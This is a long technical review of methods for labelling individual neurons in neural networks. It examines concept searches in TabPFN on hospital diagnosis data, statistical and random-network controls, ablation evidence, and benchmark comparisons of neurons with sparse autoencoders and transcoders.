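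The three results for transport accidents are no more consistent. The search picked coordinates 49, 78 and 62, even though the network's weights were the same in every task.

### How an uninformative coordinate can win

The numbers for coordinate 113 suggest another explanation. Its surprisal is 6.13 and its selectivity is 0.73, so its surprisals for all 24 codes add up to about 8.4. That leaves 2.3 for the other 23 codes, an average of about 0.1 each. A surprisal of 0.1 corresponds to a rank of about 2,090 out of 2,304, so the coordinate is typically in the least informative tenth of coordinates for every code except congenital malformations.

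This could be genuine specialisation, but a coordinate that knows almost nothing about any diagnosis could produce the same pattern. Suppose a tenth of the coordinates, about 230, are like this. For any code that the rest of the network carries information about, they all rank near the bottom, with a surprisal of about 0.05. Now suppose that two of the 24 codes are so rare or so hard to predict that no coordinate carries much information about them. The ranking for these two codes is then mostly noise, and each uninformative coordinate has a chance of 5 in 2,304 of reaching the top five. With 230 coordinates and two codes, about one should do so. Its selectivity would be around

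6.13 / (6.13 + 22 × 0.05 + 1) ≈ 0.74

which is almost exactly what Knauer and Rodner found. Their formula gives this a p-value of about one in a million, although in this example we should expect it to happen about once per search. The formula goes wrong because it treats a coordinate's surprisals for different codes as independent, whereas an uninformative coordinate has low surprisals for all the predictable codes at once.

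The published results don't show that this happened, but congenital malformations and transport accidents are plausible candidates for the two unpredictable codes. The data include only adults, and hardly anything in a patient's history or blood pressure would identify a road accident. Knauer and Rodner list the independence assumption and the possible effect of scarce data among their limitations.

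### The comparison with sparse probes

Knauer and Rodner compared their search with two kinds of sparse probe, each of which chose one coordinate per code. For the first, they trained one classifier per code on all the coordinates and kept the coordinate that contributed most to its predictions, as measured by SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. For the second, they trained a separate classifier on each coordinate and kept the coordinate whose classifier fitted the labels best.

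On a plot of surprisal against selectivity, the search beat both probing methods. At worst it would have tied, because it checks every neuron-concept pair, including those the probes chose, and keeps the ones with the best surprisal and selectivity. The probes were also optimized only for prediction, not for selectivity.

The comparison shows that the coordinate that best predicts a code is often not the most selective one, but not that the search finds better coordinates by any standard other than its own. That would require comparing both methods on a test that neither optimises, such as how well people can guess a code from the patients on whom the coordinate is highest.

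### A second search with a stricter test

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, April 2026) presents an interactive tool for exploring such pairs and a new analysis of the same hospital's data. The paper addresses several of the problems above.

Saliency is now the mutual information, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, instead of a rank, so a coordinate with a weak association gets a low score even if it ranks first. Selectivity is the share of a coordinate's total saliency that belongs to one code.

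Knauer and colleagues also dropped every code with fewer than 100 cases. This reduced the 5,684 low-level codes to 354 and the 1,239 middle-level codes to 282, but kept all 24 top-level codes. They then removed patients from the training set who also appeared in the test set. At least 30,000 patients must have been in both, because the sets contain 182,588 and 65,169 distinct patients and the whole database has only 216,877.

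A permutation test replaces the formula for the p-value, and works as follows:

1. Shuffle the patients, so that each patient's complete set of codes goes to a randomly chosen other patient. Codes that tend to occur together still do, but any link between codes and activations is gone.
2. Calculate the scores for the shuffled data and record the highest.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often the highest shuffled score is at least as large as the real score of a given pair.

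Using the highest score from each shuffle (a max-statistic correction) accounts for the number of pairs, because a real pair has to score higher than the best pair produced by chance. The test doesn't need the surprisals or the codes to be independent. It also treats uninformative coordinates more fairly, because shuffling makes every coordinate uninformative and so measures how selective such coordinates can look by luck. Knauer and colleagues calculate one p-value for saliency and one for selectivity this way, then combine them with a Bonferroni correction.

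The newer model in this study has 24 layers, again with 192 coordinates each, for a total of 4,608. Under 1% of these coordinates, or at most 46, passed.

The scores still depend on the list of codes. A coordinate with a saliency of 0.30 for one code and 0.01 for each of the others has a selectivity of 0.57 among the 24 top-level codes, 0.10 among the 282 middle-level ones and 0.08 among the 354 low-level ones. This is why the significant pairs form two separate clusters in the published plots, with top-level codes at high selectivities and all the others at low ones.

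Knauer and colleagues repeated the comparison with sparse probes, which missed the most selective pairs. They infer that finding such pairs requires an exhaustive search, but they again judged the probes by the scores that the search maximises.

### Different concepts the second time

| Task | January: winning code | April: codes on the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | Mental and behavioural disorders; depressive episode |
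| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | Mental and behavioural disorders; depressive episode |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | Mental and behavioural disorders; depressive episode; heart failure |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | Cancers; obesity; fluid and electrolyte disorders; circulatory diseases |

Neither of January's winning codes appears on any of April's fronts, although both were presumably still among the 24 candidates. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first lists only the knee and the second lists the whole front. But April's results are more consistent with each other. Intensive care and the critical outcome, which are nearly the same task, now give the same two codes.

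The new codes also make more sense as properties of the input. Xie and colleagues built part of their table from the diagnosis codes of a patient's earlier hospital stays, which they grouped into standard lists of chronic conditions. One of these lists, the Elixhauser index, has a category for each of the four narrower codes that the April search found: depression, obesity, heart failure, and fluid and electrolyte disorders. Neither search paper specifies which records the concept labels came from, so the overlap between inputs and labels could be even closer.

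A coordinate could therefore score highly for depression by copying the depression column. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, found evidence that the network copies inputs this way. They gave the earlier version of TabPFN some tables in which the answer was a·b + c, and trained linear probes on the part of the network that holds the answer. By layer 5, the probes could recover a, b and c separately.

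Coordinate 162 in layer 0 is associated with code E87, which covers disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. Its saliency is 0.12 lower for E86, volume depletion, even though both codes belong to the same input column. Knauer and colleagues take this as a sign that the network does more than copy the column, because it distinguishes conditions that the column groups together.

A copy of the column could show the same difference if one code is more common. Suppose 20% of patients have only E87, 5% have only E86, and the column is 1 for both groups and 0 for everyone else. A coordinate that copies the column has the same value for both groups, but its mutual information is 0.38 nats with E87 and 0.07 with E86. Showing that the coordinate distinguishes the two codes would require comparing its values for the two groups directly.

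Their other example, coordinate 145 in layer 22, is harder to explain as a copy of a single input column. It is associated with circulatory diseases as a whole, and in patients with such a disease, irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure are among the four input columns it shares the most information with. Knauer and colleagues suggest that it combines related inputs. It may also partly track age, which is associated with most circulatory diseases and was the most important variable for predicting admission in the work of Xie and colleagues. Knauer and colleagues did not change either coordinate to see whether TabPFN's predictions changed with it. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) seems to contain the earliest causal tests of this kind of model, but it looked at attention heads.

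### Why the second search isn't a replication

Too much changed between the January and April searches to tell whether January's findings failed to replicate. The April study used the model from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), while the January study used its predecessor. According to *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), the newer model has 10.7 million parameters and the older one 7.2 million. Coordinate 113 in one has no particular relationship to coordinate 113 in the other, just as neuron numbers don't carry over between two separately trained language models. The patients, the list of codes, the score and the significance test also changed. Congenital malformations may have dropped out because the link was never real, because the new score gives less credit to weak associations, or because the new model represents patients differently.

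Changing one thing at a time would separate these explanations. The simplest check is to apply the April score to the January model and patients. If coordinate 113 no longer stands out, the ranks were probably responsible. Another check is to keep the January model and score but use new patients.

A coordinate may not keep its meaning from one table to the next, even when the model's weights stay the same. Gupta and colleagues gave TabPFN many separate tables whose answers had the form αx + βy, with different values of α and β in each table. When they pooled the activations from all the tables, a probe could not recover α and β, even on its training examples. When they merged everything into one large table, with an extra column to show which values applied, a probe succeeded. They conclude that the model encodes the same quantity differently each time it receives a new table. If that also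 holds for diagnoses, a hospital that found a heart-failure coordinate in this year's table would have to repeat the search for next year's.

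## What a high-scoring neuron does not show

A permutation test that corrects for the number of neuron-label pairs tested can establish that a neuron and a label are associated in a particular dataset. A high score does not by itself show that the neuron responds only to this concept, that the network learned it during training, or that the network's answers depend on it. Each of these common conclusions needs a separate test.

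### The strongest activations are the clearest

In 2021, researchers described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early transformer from Google. Single neurons and linear combinations of neurons seemed to encode one simple concept but actually encoded something far more complex. The researchers attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the fact that common text datasets each cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

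Suppose a neuron responds to lists of names. The passages that activate it most would be cast lists in a collection of film reviews and team sheets in a collection of sports news. Someone with only one of these collections would choose too narrow a label and find nothing to contradict it. The BERT work therefore recommended testing a label on several datasets.

Even within one dataset, the top examples can mislead. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this with a sorting test on Gemma 3 4B, a more recent Google model. In each trial, a language model judge saw ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then decided which of the two units a further passage activates. Random guessing would be right half the time.

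The judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the passages were those that activated each unit most strongly. The researchers then sorted each unit's passages by activation, split them into ten equal groups and drew one from each group. With these passages, neurons did noticeably worse than transcoder features, as the toy models would predict. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the weaker activations form several groups, each with a coherent theme, so they aren't just noise.

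The sorting test is fairly lenient. It counts a neuron as active on a token only if the neuron is among the most active units in the layer, so the judge never sees the weakest activations. A polysemantic neuron can also pass. If a neuron responds to both Korean text and academic citations, the ten passages will probably include some of each, and the judge can easily match a new Korean passage to them. A good score shows that a unit's passages are easy to tell apart from another unit's, which is a weaker property than having only one meaning.

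### Predicting a concept without representing it

The experiment with 1,500 two-word phrases shows a different problem. For each phrase, Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,600 passages that end with it, 800 that contain only the second word, and 800 that contain only the first. They then selected the neurons that best separated the passages with the phrase from the others.

The neurons' high average AUC depends on how many of them a probe may use. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, single neurons averaged 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and sets of eight averaged 0.98 to 0.99. Single transcoder features averaged 0.96 to 0.99. The comparison of top passages used the best single unit for each phrase, and transcoder features matched 75.6% of the phrases while neurons matched almost none.

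A confusion table shows how a neuron can predict a concept well while mostly responding to other things. The proportions below come from a simulation by Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, of a concept that is present in one input out of 1,000. Scaled to 10,000 inputs, they are:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
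|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 9 | 491 |
| Neuron inactive | 1 | 9,499 |

The neuron is active on nine of the ten inputs that contain the concept and inactive on 95% of the rest, which gives an AUC of about 0.93. But only 9 of the 500 inputs that activate it contain the concept, a precision of 1.8%. If the neuron responds equally strongly to all kinds of input that activate it, the chance that its top example contains the concept is also 1.8%.

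Suppose somebody tests the same neuron on 1,600 inputs with the concept and 1,600 without it. The neuron will be active on 1,440 of the first group and about 79 of the second, so its precision rises to 95%. The AUC stays at 0.93 because it is based on pairs of inputs, one from each group, and so doesn't depend on how common each group is.

Real phrases can be much rarer than one in 1,000. A phrase qualified for the experiment if it occurred at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens. At that minimum frequency, if a neuron had the same rates as the one in the table, about one in 18,000 of its activations would be on the phrase. A balanced test is useful for finding candidates, but precision has to be measured on text in which the concept is as rare as it normally is.

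Two transcoders with the same high AUCs showed a similar difference. On the model Qwen 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared an ordinary transcoder with a version trained so that smaller subsets of its features could also work alone. The selected feature's top passage contained the phrase in 2.6% of cases for the ordinary version and 21.7% for the other version. The researchers are unsure how far the original model represents the phrases for which a transcoder has a feature.

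Neurons may also do better in models with more of them. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 90,000 expert neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 neurons per layer in the dense Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best neuron's top passage contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

### What an untrained network would score

A neuron may pass these tests even if training did little to shape it. French text contains different tokens from English text, so a neuron with random weights will have a different average activation on the two. Among thousands of such neurons, the best could separate the languages quite well. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because the neuron's activation really does differ between the languages. The right control is to replace the network's weights with random ones and repeat the analysis.

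Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for SAE features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights in each matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of both the original and randomised models.

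To score a feature, one language model wrote an explanation of what activates it. A model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage really activate the feature. Features from the trained and randomised versions of the largest Pythia model had similar scores. As a further control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, which removes any consistent link between a token and its representation. Scores then fell nearly to chance, which shows that the test can give low scores.

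The scores were similar because simple features are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activations are spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "the" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it generally stayed lower and did not rise this way. Many of their features responded to only one or a few tokens, and an explanation of such a feature can be accurate without revealing anything about what the network learned.

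Random networks don't always score so well. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare the way many concepts in language are.

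None of this measures how well raw neurons do in a random network. But a neuron search needs no second model, so repeating it on a randomised copy of the network takes little compute. This control matters most for single-word neurons, because a random network can also track individual tokens.

### Removing a selective neuron

A network may contain a neuron that tracks a concept but make little use of it. Researchers test for this by changing the neuron and checking whether the output changes. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* reported an early test of this kind on image classifiers. The researchers set units to zero one at a time and compared the increase in loss with each unit's score on their selectivity index, which is highest for a unit that responds to only one class.

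A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, and many highly selective units could be set to zero with hardly any effect. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation.

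The replacement value matters in such a test. In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to their average activation did more harm than setting them to zero, so the researchers used zero throughout. They also measured selectivity only for the classes the network had to predict. A unit that detects fur or wheels helps with several classes and would score low, so the result may not apply to concepts in general.

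Average loss can also hide a unit's effect on a single class. If a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes and removing a unit lowers its accuracy on just one of them by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) looked at each class separately and found that individual units did matter for particular classes. They mattered more than directions obtained by randomly rotating the layer's axes, though only slightly more for overall accuracy. The class that lost the most accuracy was not always the one the unit was selective for, so a unit's label can be a poor guide to what it does.

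Removing a neuron can have little effect even when the network depends on its signal, because the next layer may be able to get the same signal from another neuron. This may apply to both the sentiment neuron and Pythia's French neuron. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite a study in which removing the sentiment neuron had equivocal effects on performance. Removing similar neurons together is a better test in such cases.

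Shabalin and Piotrowski did something close to this for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. They started from the 28 neurons in layer 18 that *Arithmetic in the Wild* had identified, and looked in transcoders for features whose weights closely matched those neurons. When they removed these features' contributions, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. The earlier work had shown that the 28 neurons could do most of the layer's share of the task without the others, and the new result shows that the model does badly without their contribution. At least for this task, the two results together are much better evidence that the model uses these neurons than a correlation would be. Researchers can also steer neurons to see whether the output changes in the direction the label predicts.

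### Whether the label is right

So far the label itself has been taken for granted. But a search picks the label with the highest score on a particular sample, and another sample might give another winner. Yan and colleagues worked out how large a sample has to be. If n inputs are a random sample and a fraction ρ of them contain the concept, then with probability 1 − δ the measured AUC is within

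r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

of its true value. With 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, r is 0.03 if half the inputs contain the concept. If only one in 1,000 does, r is 0.43, which guarantees almost nothing. Searching through many labels costs surprisingly little by comparison. To cover 1,000 labels at once, one replaces δ with δ/1,000, and in the balanced case r grows only from 0.03 to 0.05. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are smaller.

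Yan and colleagues also propose a stability check that works with any search method. They draw a new sample of the same size from the original inputs, with replacement, and rerun the search, repeating this 100 times. For each neuron, they then keep the smallest set of labels that covers the results of at least 95 runs. A smaller set means the neuron's label is more stable. On the image classifier ResNet-50, labels from Network Dissection were more stable than those from CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons with words using a model trained on images and text. CLIP-Dissect's labels were also more abstract and included "fostering" and "bibliographic".

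Their guarantee that the set contains the right label holds only if that label is on the list and beats every other label by some margin. Repeated samples from the same data also share its gaps. Yan and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity but really responds to markings added by a particular hospital. If every patient with lung opacity in the data came from that hospital, the wrong label would win in every run. The cast lists in the film reviews pose the same problem.

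New inputs can separate the two explanations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects the 20 images that activate a neuron most, groups similar ones and proposes labels for each group. It then generates new pictures from each label and counts how often they activate the neuron. For neuron 162 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, the proposed labels included "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The beard pictures activated the neuron 26% of the time and the coat pictures 98%.

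In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, pictures generated from this method's labels activated the matching neurons 86% of the time, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect's labels. The comparison probably favours the new method, which filters out neurons without a clear preference and uses this same activation test to reject bad labels. The test also covers only one kind of error. A neuron that responds to all fur would pass with the label "curly dense coat", because the test includes no pictures of straight-haired animals. Checking whether a neuron is as selective as its label implies also requires inputs that resemble examples of the concept but lack it.

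### Concepts that switch a neuron off

Labels usually name something that activates a neuron, but a neuron can also depend on something being absent. Suppose a neuron in a dog classifier computes

a = ReLU(2·coat − 3·snout)

where "coat" is 1 if the picture shows the reddish coat of an Irish setter and "snout" is 1 if it shows the snout of a spaniel. With the coat alone, the neuron's activation is 2. With both, the sum is −1 and the ReLU sets it to zero. The top pictures will all show the coat, and nothing in them will reveal that a spaniel's snout would have switched the neuron off.

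A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an encoded absence. It reports that such neurons are common and that image classifiers trained on ImageNet use them, especially to tell apart similar classes such as dog breeds.

To test whether standard methods would reveal what suppresses an output, researchers built a small network by hand, so that they knew exactly what each output did. One output responds to rightward motion and is suppressed by leftward motion, like a motion detector in the fly. The inputs that gave this output its lowest value showed the role of leftward motion, but the inputs that activated it most and a map of the pixels that contributed to it did not.

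These low values have to be measured before the ReLU. In the example above, a picture with only the snout gives −3 before the ReLU and an empty picture gives 0, but both give 0 afterwards. Most searches use activations after the ReLU, so unless something else is activating the neuron at the same time, they can't tell a concept that suppresses it from one that has no effect on it.

Some search methods allow labels that contain "not". Hesse and colleagues point out that such a label may mean only that the neuron's active region and the concept don't overlap in the dataset. Showing that the concept suppresses the neuron requires adding the concept to an input that otherwise activates the neuron.

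### When a search finds nothing

If a search of every neuron finds no good match for a concept, the network may still represent it with several neurons together. For the two-word phrases, eight neurons together could detect a phrase almost perfectly even though no single neuron did. Shabalin and Piotrowski found another example when they prompted Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons were active in layer 22, and none was specific to red, but some transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did respond specifically to red.

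Leavitt and Morcos showed that an image classifier can do well with hardly any selective units. They added a term to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity of the units)

A negative α penalises selectivity during training. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, this penalty reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only around 2%. In a larger network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Rewarding selectivity with a positive α lowered accuracy in every network.

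Leavitt and Morcos found that selectivity had also fallen in the most selective linear combinations of units, which suggests that training had not merely rotated the selective directions away from the axes. A search for units devoted to single classes would have found almost nothing in these networks, even though they could still tell the classes apart. But low selectivity doesn't mean the units were uninterpretable, because the selectivity index is low for any unit that carries information about many classes, including one that responds to all animals.

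A search can also fail because the concept is in a layer nobody searched, or because it is too rare in the data for even a perfect neuron to stand out from chance. A probe that uses all of a layer's neurons is a stronger test, since it can find a concept in any direction. If the probe also fails, the concept is probably not available in a simple form on those inputs, though there are exceptions, such as the pooled TabPFN tables on which Gupta and colleagues' probe failed.

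### One good neuron among thousands

Finding a high-scoring neuron tells us little about the other neurons in its layer. For example, finding the sentiment neuron revealed little about the other 4,095 neurons in that layer. High-scoring neurons are also unlikely to be typical, since both training and the people who choose the labels seem to favour common concepts.

To estimate how many neurons are interpretable, one has to choose neurons at random and judge them without knowing their scores. The SoLU study came close to this, with 60 neurons per model, and found about 35% of neurons interpretable in ordinary models. For a random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. Halving it would take about 240 neurons.

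## Neurons and learned dictionaries scored on the same benchmarks

A figure such as 35% interpretable neurons is more informative alongside the same measurement for a learned dictionary. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested neurons and a learned dictionary on the same benchmarks, and the dictionary scored much higher. More recent comparisons on larger models have produced conflicting results, and much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers count as a neuron and which activations they examine.

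### The early case for dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues had one team member score the neurons and SAE features of a one-layer model without knowing which were which. The SoLU ratings had relied on top examples. To avoid this, the team divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. A unit earned points if the rater was confident in an explanation, if the unit's activations and effects on the output fitted that explanation, and if the explanation was specific.

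The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature interval scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0, which means the rater could not guess what it represented.

Anthropic's model Claude then wrote an explanation for each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude had to decide from the explanation alone whether the unit makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. This is good evidence for the features because SAE training uses only the activations, not their effect on the output.

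One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron that correlates best with this feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. A neuron search for Arabic would probably have returned that neuron or one like it.

This model has only 512 neurons, though, so one would expect severe superposition. One layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 18 times as many. The dictionary was also incomplete. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction removed 21% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text, whereas the neurons reproduce the layer exactly.

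### Treating the MLP as a dictionary

Ye and colleagues tested neurons with SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) designed for SAEs. The tests require each unit to have an activation and a vector that it adds to the output. An MLP's neurons already have both, so Ye and colleagues could run them through the same code as an SAE without training anything.

They did this for every layer of five models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. For comparison they used published SAEs that reconstruct the MLP's output, and published transcoders where these existed. The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries have about 16,000 features, compared with 9,216 neurons in the layer.

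They also tried two variants of the neurons. The top-k variant keeps the k neurons with the largest activations on each token, usually ten, and sets the rest to zero, which makes the layer sparse like an SAE. The normalised variant multiplies each activation by the length of the neuron's column in V. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a column of length 3 then counts as 6, ahead of one with an activation of 5 and a column of length 1. Normalising made almost no difference because the columns in these models have similar lengths.

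The main measures work as follows:

- Sparse probing measures how accurately a few units predict a labelled concept, such as sentiment, on new text.
- The explanation score follows a method from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025). GPT-4o describes a unit from passages that activate it, then uses the description to judge which of 14 new passages do so.
- Absorption looks at units for the first letter of a word. It is high when the main unit for a letter misses some words and other units make up for it.
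- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused two correlated properties, such as gender and profession. It removes the 20 units most closely tied to the unwanted property and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns.
- RAVEL edits one attribute of an entity, such as the continent Japan is in. "Causality" is how often the edit works, and "isolation" is how often other attributes, such as the capital, stay the same.
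- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the layer's output that the units reproduce.

The table gives results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, both middle layers. There was no transcoder for Llama. The last column is for the neurons of a randomly initialised network.

| Measure | Model | SAE | Transcoder | Neurons | Top-10 neurons | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
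| Sparse probing | Gemma | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| | Llama | 0.879 | – | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Explanation score | Gemma | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| | Llama | 0.817 | – | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | Gemma | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| | Llama | 0.097 | – | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Gemma | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
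| | Llama | 0.219 | – | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| RAVEL isolation | Gemma | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
| | Llama | 0.993 | – | 0.955 | 0.954 | – |
| RAVEL causality | Gemma | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | – |
| | Llama | 0.002 | – | 0.007 | 0.006 | – |
| Explained variance | Gemma | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| | Llama | 0.594 | – | 1.000 | 0.238 | 1.000 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders have only a limited advantage over neurons, and that future work should use neurons as a standard baseline. Whether the advantage is limited depends on the measure, but using neurons as a baseline seems right to me on any reading of the table.

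### What a random network scores

On sparse probing, the SAE beats the neurons by 0.019 on Gemma and 0.003 on Llama. The paper's text describes neurons as "comparable or slightly better", but in these two layers they are slightly worse. The random network is not far behind, scoring 0.798 on Gemma. Training the model adds 0.029 to the neurons' accuracy there, and training an SAE as well adds another 0.019. Most of the accuracy must come from something that even random weights preserve, such as which words a passage contains. Ye and colleagues suggest that the probes may be learning unintended signals in the data. Because the random network scores so high, the test leaves very little room to rank the methods.

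The top-10 neurons score below the random network on both models. The random network kept all its neurons, so this result doesn't show that trained neurons carry less information than random ones. Keeping only ten of 9,216 neurons probably discards many weak signals that a probe could have used.

The published error margins are of limited help in judging the small gap between the SAE and the neurons, because they measure the spread across datasets, and some datasets are harder than others for every method. On Gemma, the margins are about ±0.16 for both, far more than the gap. They would overlap almost completely even if an SAE beat the neurons by 0.02 on every dataset. Comparing the methods one dataset at a time would show whether the small lead is consistent.

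The random network also casts doubt on the neurons' best result, an absorption score of practically zero, which Ye and colleagues count as an advantage over SAEs. Neurons in the random network score nearly as well, so a low score doesn't require units that represent letters cleanly.

### Easy to explain or complete

The gap is clearer on the explanation score, where raw neurons are about 0.07 behind the SAE on both models. However, these scores are meaningful only relative to each other and to the random network. According to the paper, exactly two of the 14 test passages activate the unit. If so, a judge that called every passage inactive would be right on 12 of 14, or 0.86, which is higher than any score in the table.

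Keeping only the top ten neurons nearly closes the gap. A neuron then counts as active only when it is among the ten strongest in the layer, which excludes its weaker, usually more confusing activations from the test. Excluding them also loses much of the layer's output. The ten neurons reproduce 16% of the variance in Gemma's MLP output, compared with 70% for the SAE, which has about 100 features active at a time.

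All the neurons together reproduce the layer's output perfectly but are harder to explain than the SAE. Keeping only the top ten (k = 10) makes them about as easy to explain as the SAE but leaves out most of the output. When Ye and colleagues varied k on Gemma, larger values gave better probing scores and worse explanation scores. A comparison at equal explained variance would be fairer than one at k = 10.

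Having more neurons doesn't seem to help. Across seven Pythia models with 2,048 to 20,480 neurons per layer, the explanation score for raw neurons fell from 0.727 to 0.693, and sparse probing scores showed no clear trend.

### Tests that change the model

Dictionaries have their largest relative lead on spurious correlation removal. On Gemma, the SAE recovers 17% of the lost accuracy, while the neurons recover 4%. On Llama, the neurons do no better than random ones. If this result is reliable, it matters more than a small difference in probing, because the test requires units that can be removed without also removing other information.

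This measure is also one of the least stable. Scores range from below 0.1 to above 0.4 depending on how many units the test removes, and the margin for the SAE on Llama is ±0.32. Ye and colleagues therefore treat it with caution. Removing the same number of units may also be unfair to neurons, because twenty features are a large part of the hundred or so that an SAE uses on a token, whereas twenty neurons are about 0.2% of Gemma's layer.

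They put more weight on RAVEL, whose results are consistent across models. But the causality scores are close to zero for every method. On Gemma, about one in 80 neuron edits and one in 500 SAE edits change the intended attribute. An edit that does nothing would score 0 on causality and a perfect 1 on isolation, so the high isolation scores may only show that the edits were too weak to change anything. Because every method fails on causality, we can't use RAVEL to tell which is better.

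### Human ratings of the same layer

One of the researchers also rated 50 randomly chosen units of each kind from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, based on the ten passages that activated each unit most. "Superficial" units respond to something like a particular word, and "conceptual" units respond to a broader theme, such as the coast or recipes.

| Kind of unit | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
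|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top-10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Similar shares of neurons (28%) and SAE features (30%) are interpretable. The share is higher for transcoder features, at 54%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 50 units of each kind, but most of the additional interpretable features are superficial. For conceptual units alone, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a sample this size could easily fail to show a moderate difference.

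The rating was not fully blind, because the rater could often recognize raw neurons by their activations, which tended to be small and variable. In a separate task, after some practice, the rater identified the source of these neurons correctly 86% of the time. Accuracy for the other three kinds was between 13% and 28%, where guessing would give 25%.

These results differ greatly from those of Bricken and colleagues, whose rater found the typical neuron meaningless and the typical feature clear. The choice of passages must explain part of the difference. Ye and colleagues showed their rater only the passages with the strongest activations, and on such passages neurons also did about as well as transcoder features in Shabalin and Piotrowski's sorting test. Another reason the neurons matched the SAE is that this SAE did badly, with 70% of its features uninterpretable too.

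### Facts about the world

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, reached the opposite conclusion on two of the same models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used ParaRel, a collection of prompts about facts, such as "The capital of Flanders is", and removed the units that seemed responsible for each answer. Their measure is the relative fall in the probability p of the right answer:

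ΔProb = (p_before − p_after) / p_before

Removing SAE features from the residual stream after the MLP gave a ΔProb of about 0.85, 1.9 times the figure for neurons. Removing the best single feature gave about 0.6, three times the figure for the best single neuron. Features were also easier to explain. When GPT-4o-mini predicted feature activations from an explanation, the average correlation with the real activations was about 0.6, four times the figure for neurons.

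Residual stream features have a built-in advantage in the removal test because the stream contains the output of all earlier layers, while a neuron contributes to only one layer's output. But this explains little of the gap, since features from SAEs trained on the MLP's own activations still gave a ΔProb of roughly 0.77, compared with about 0.45 for neurons.

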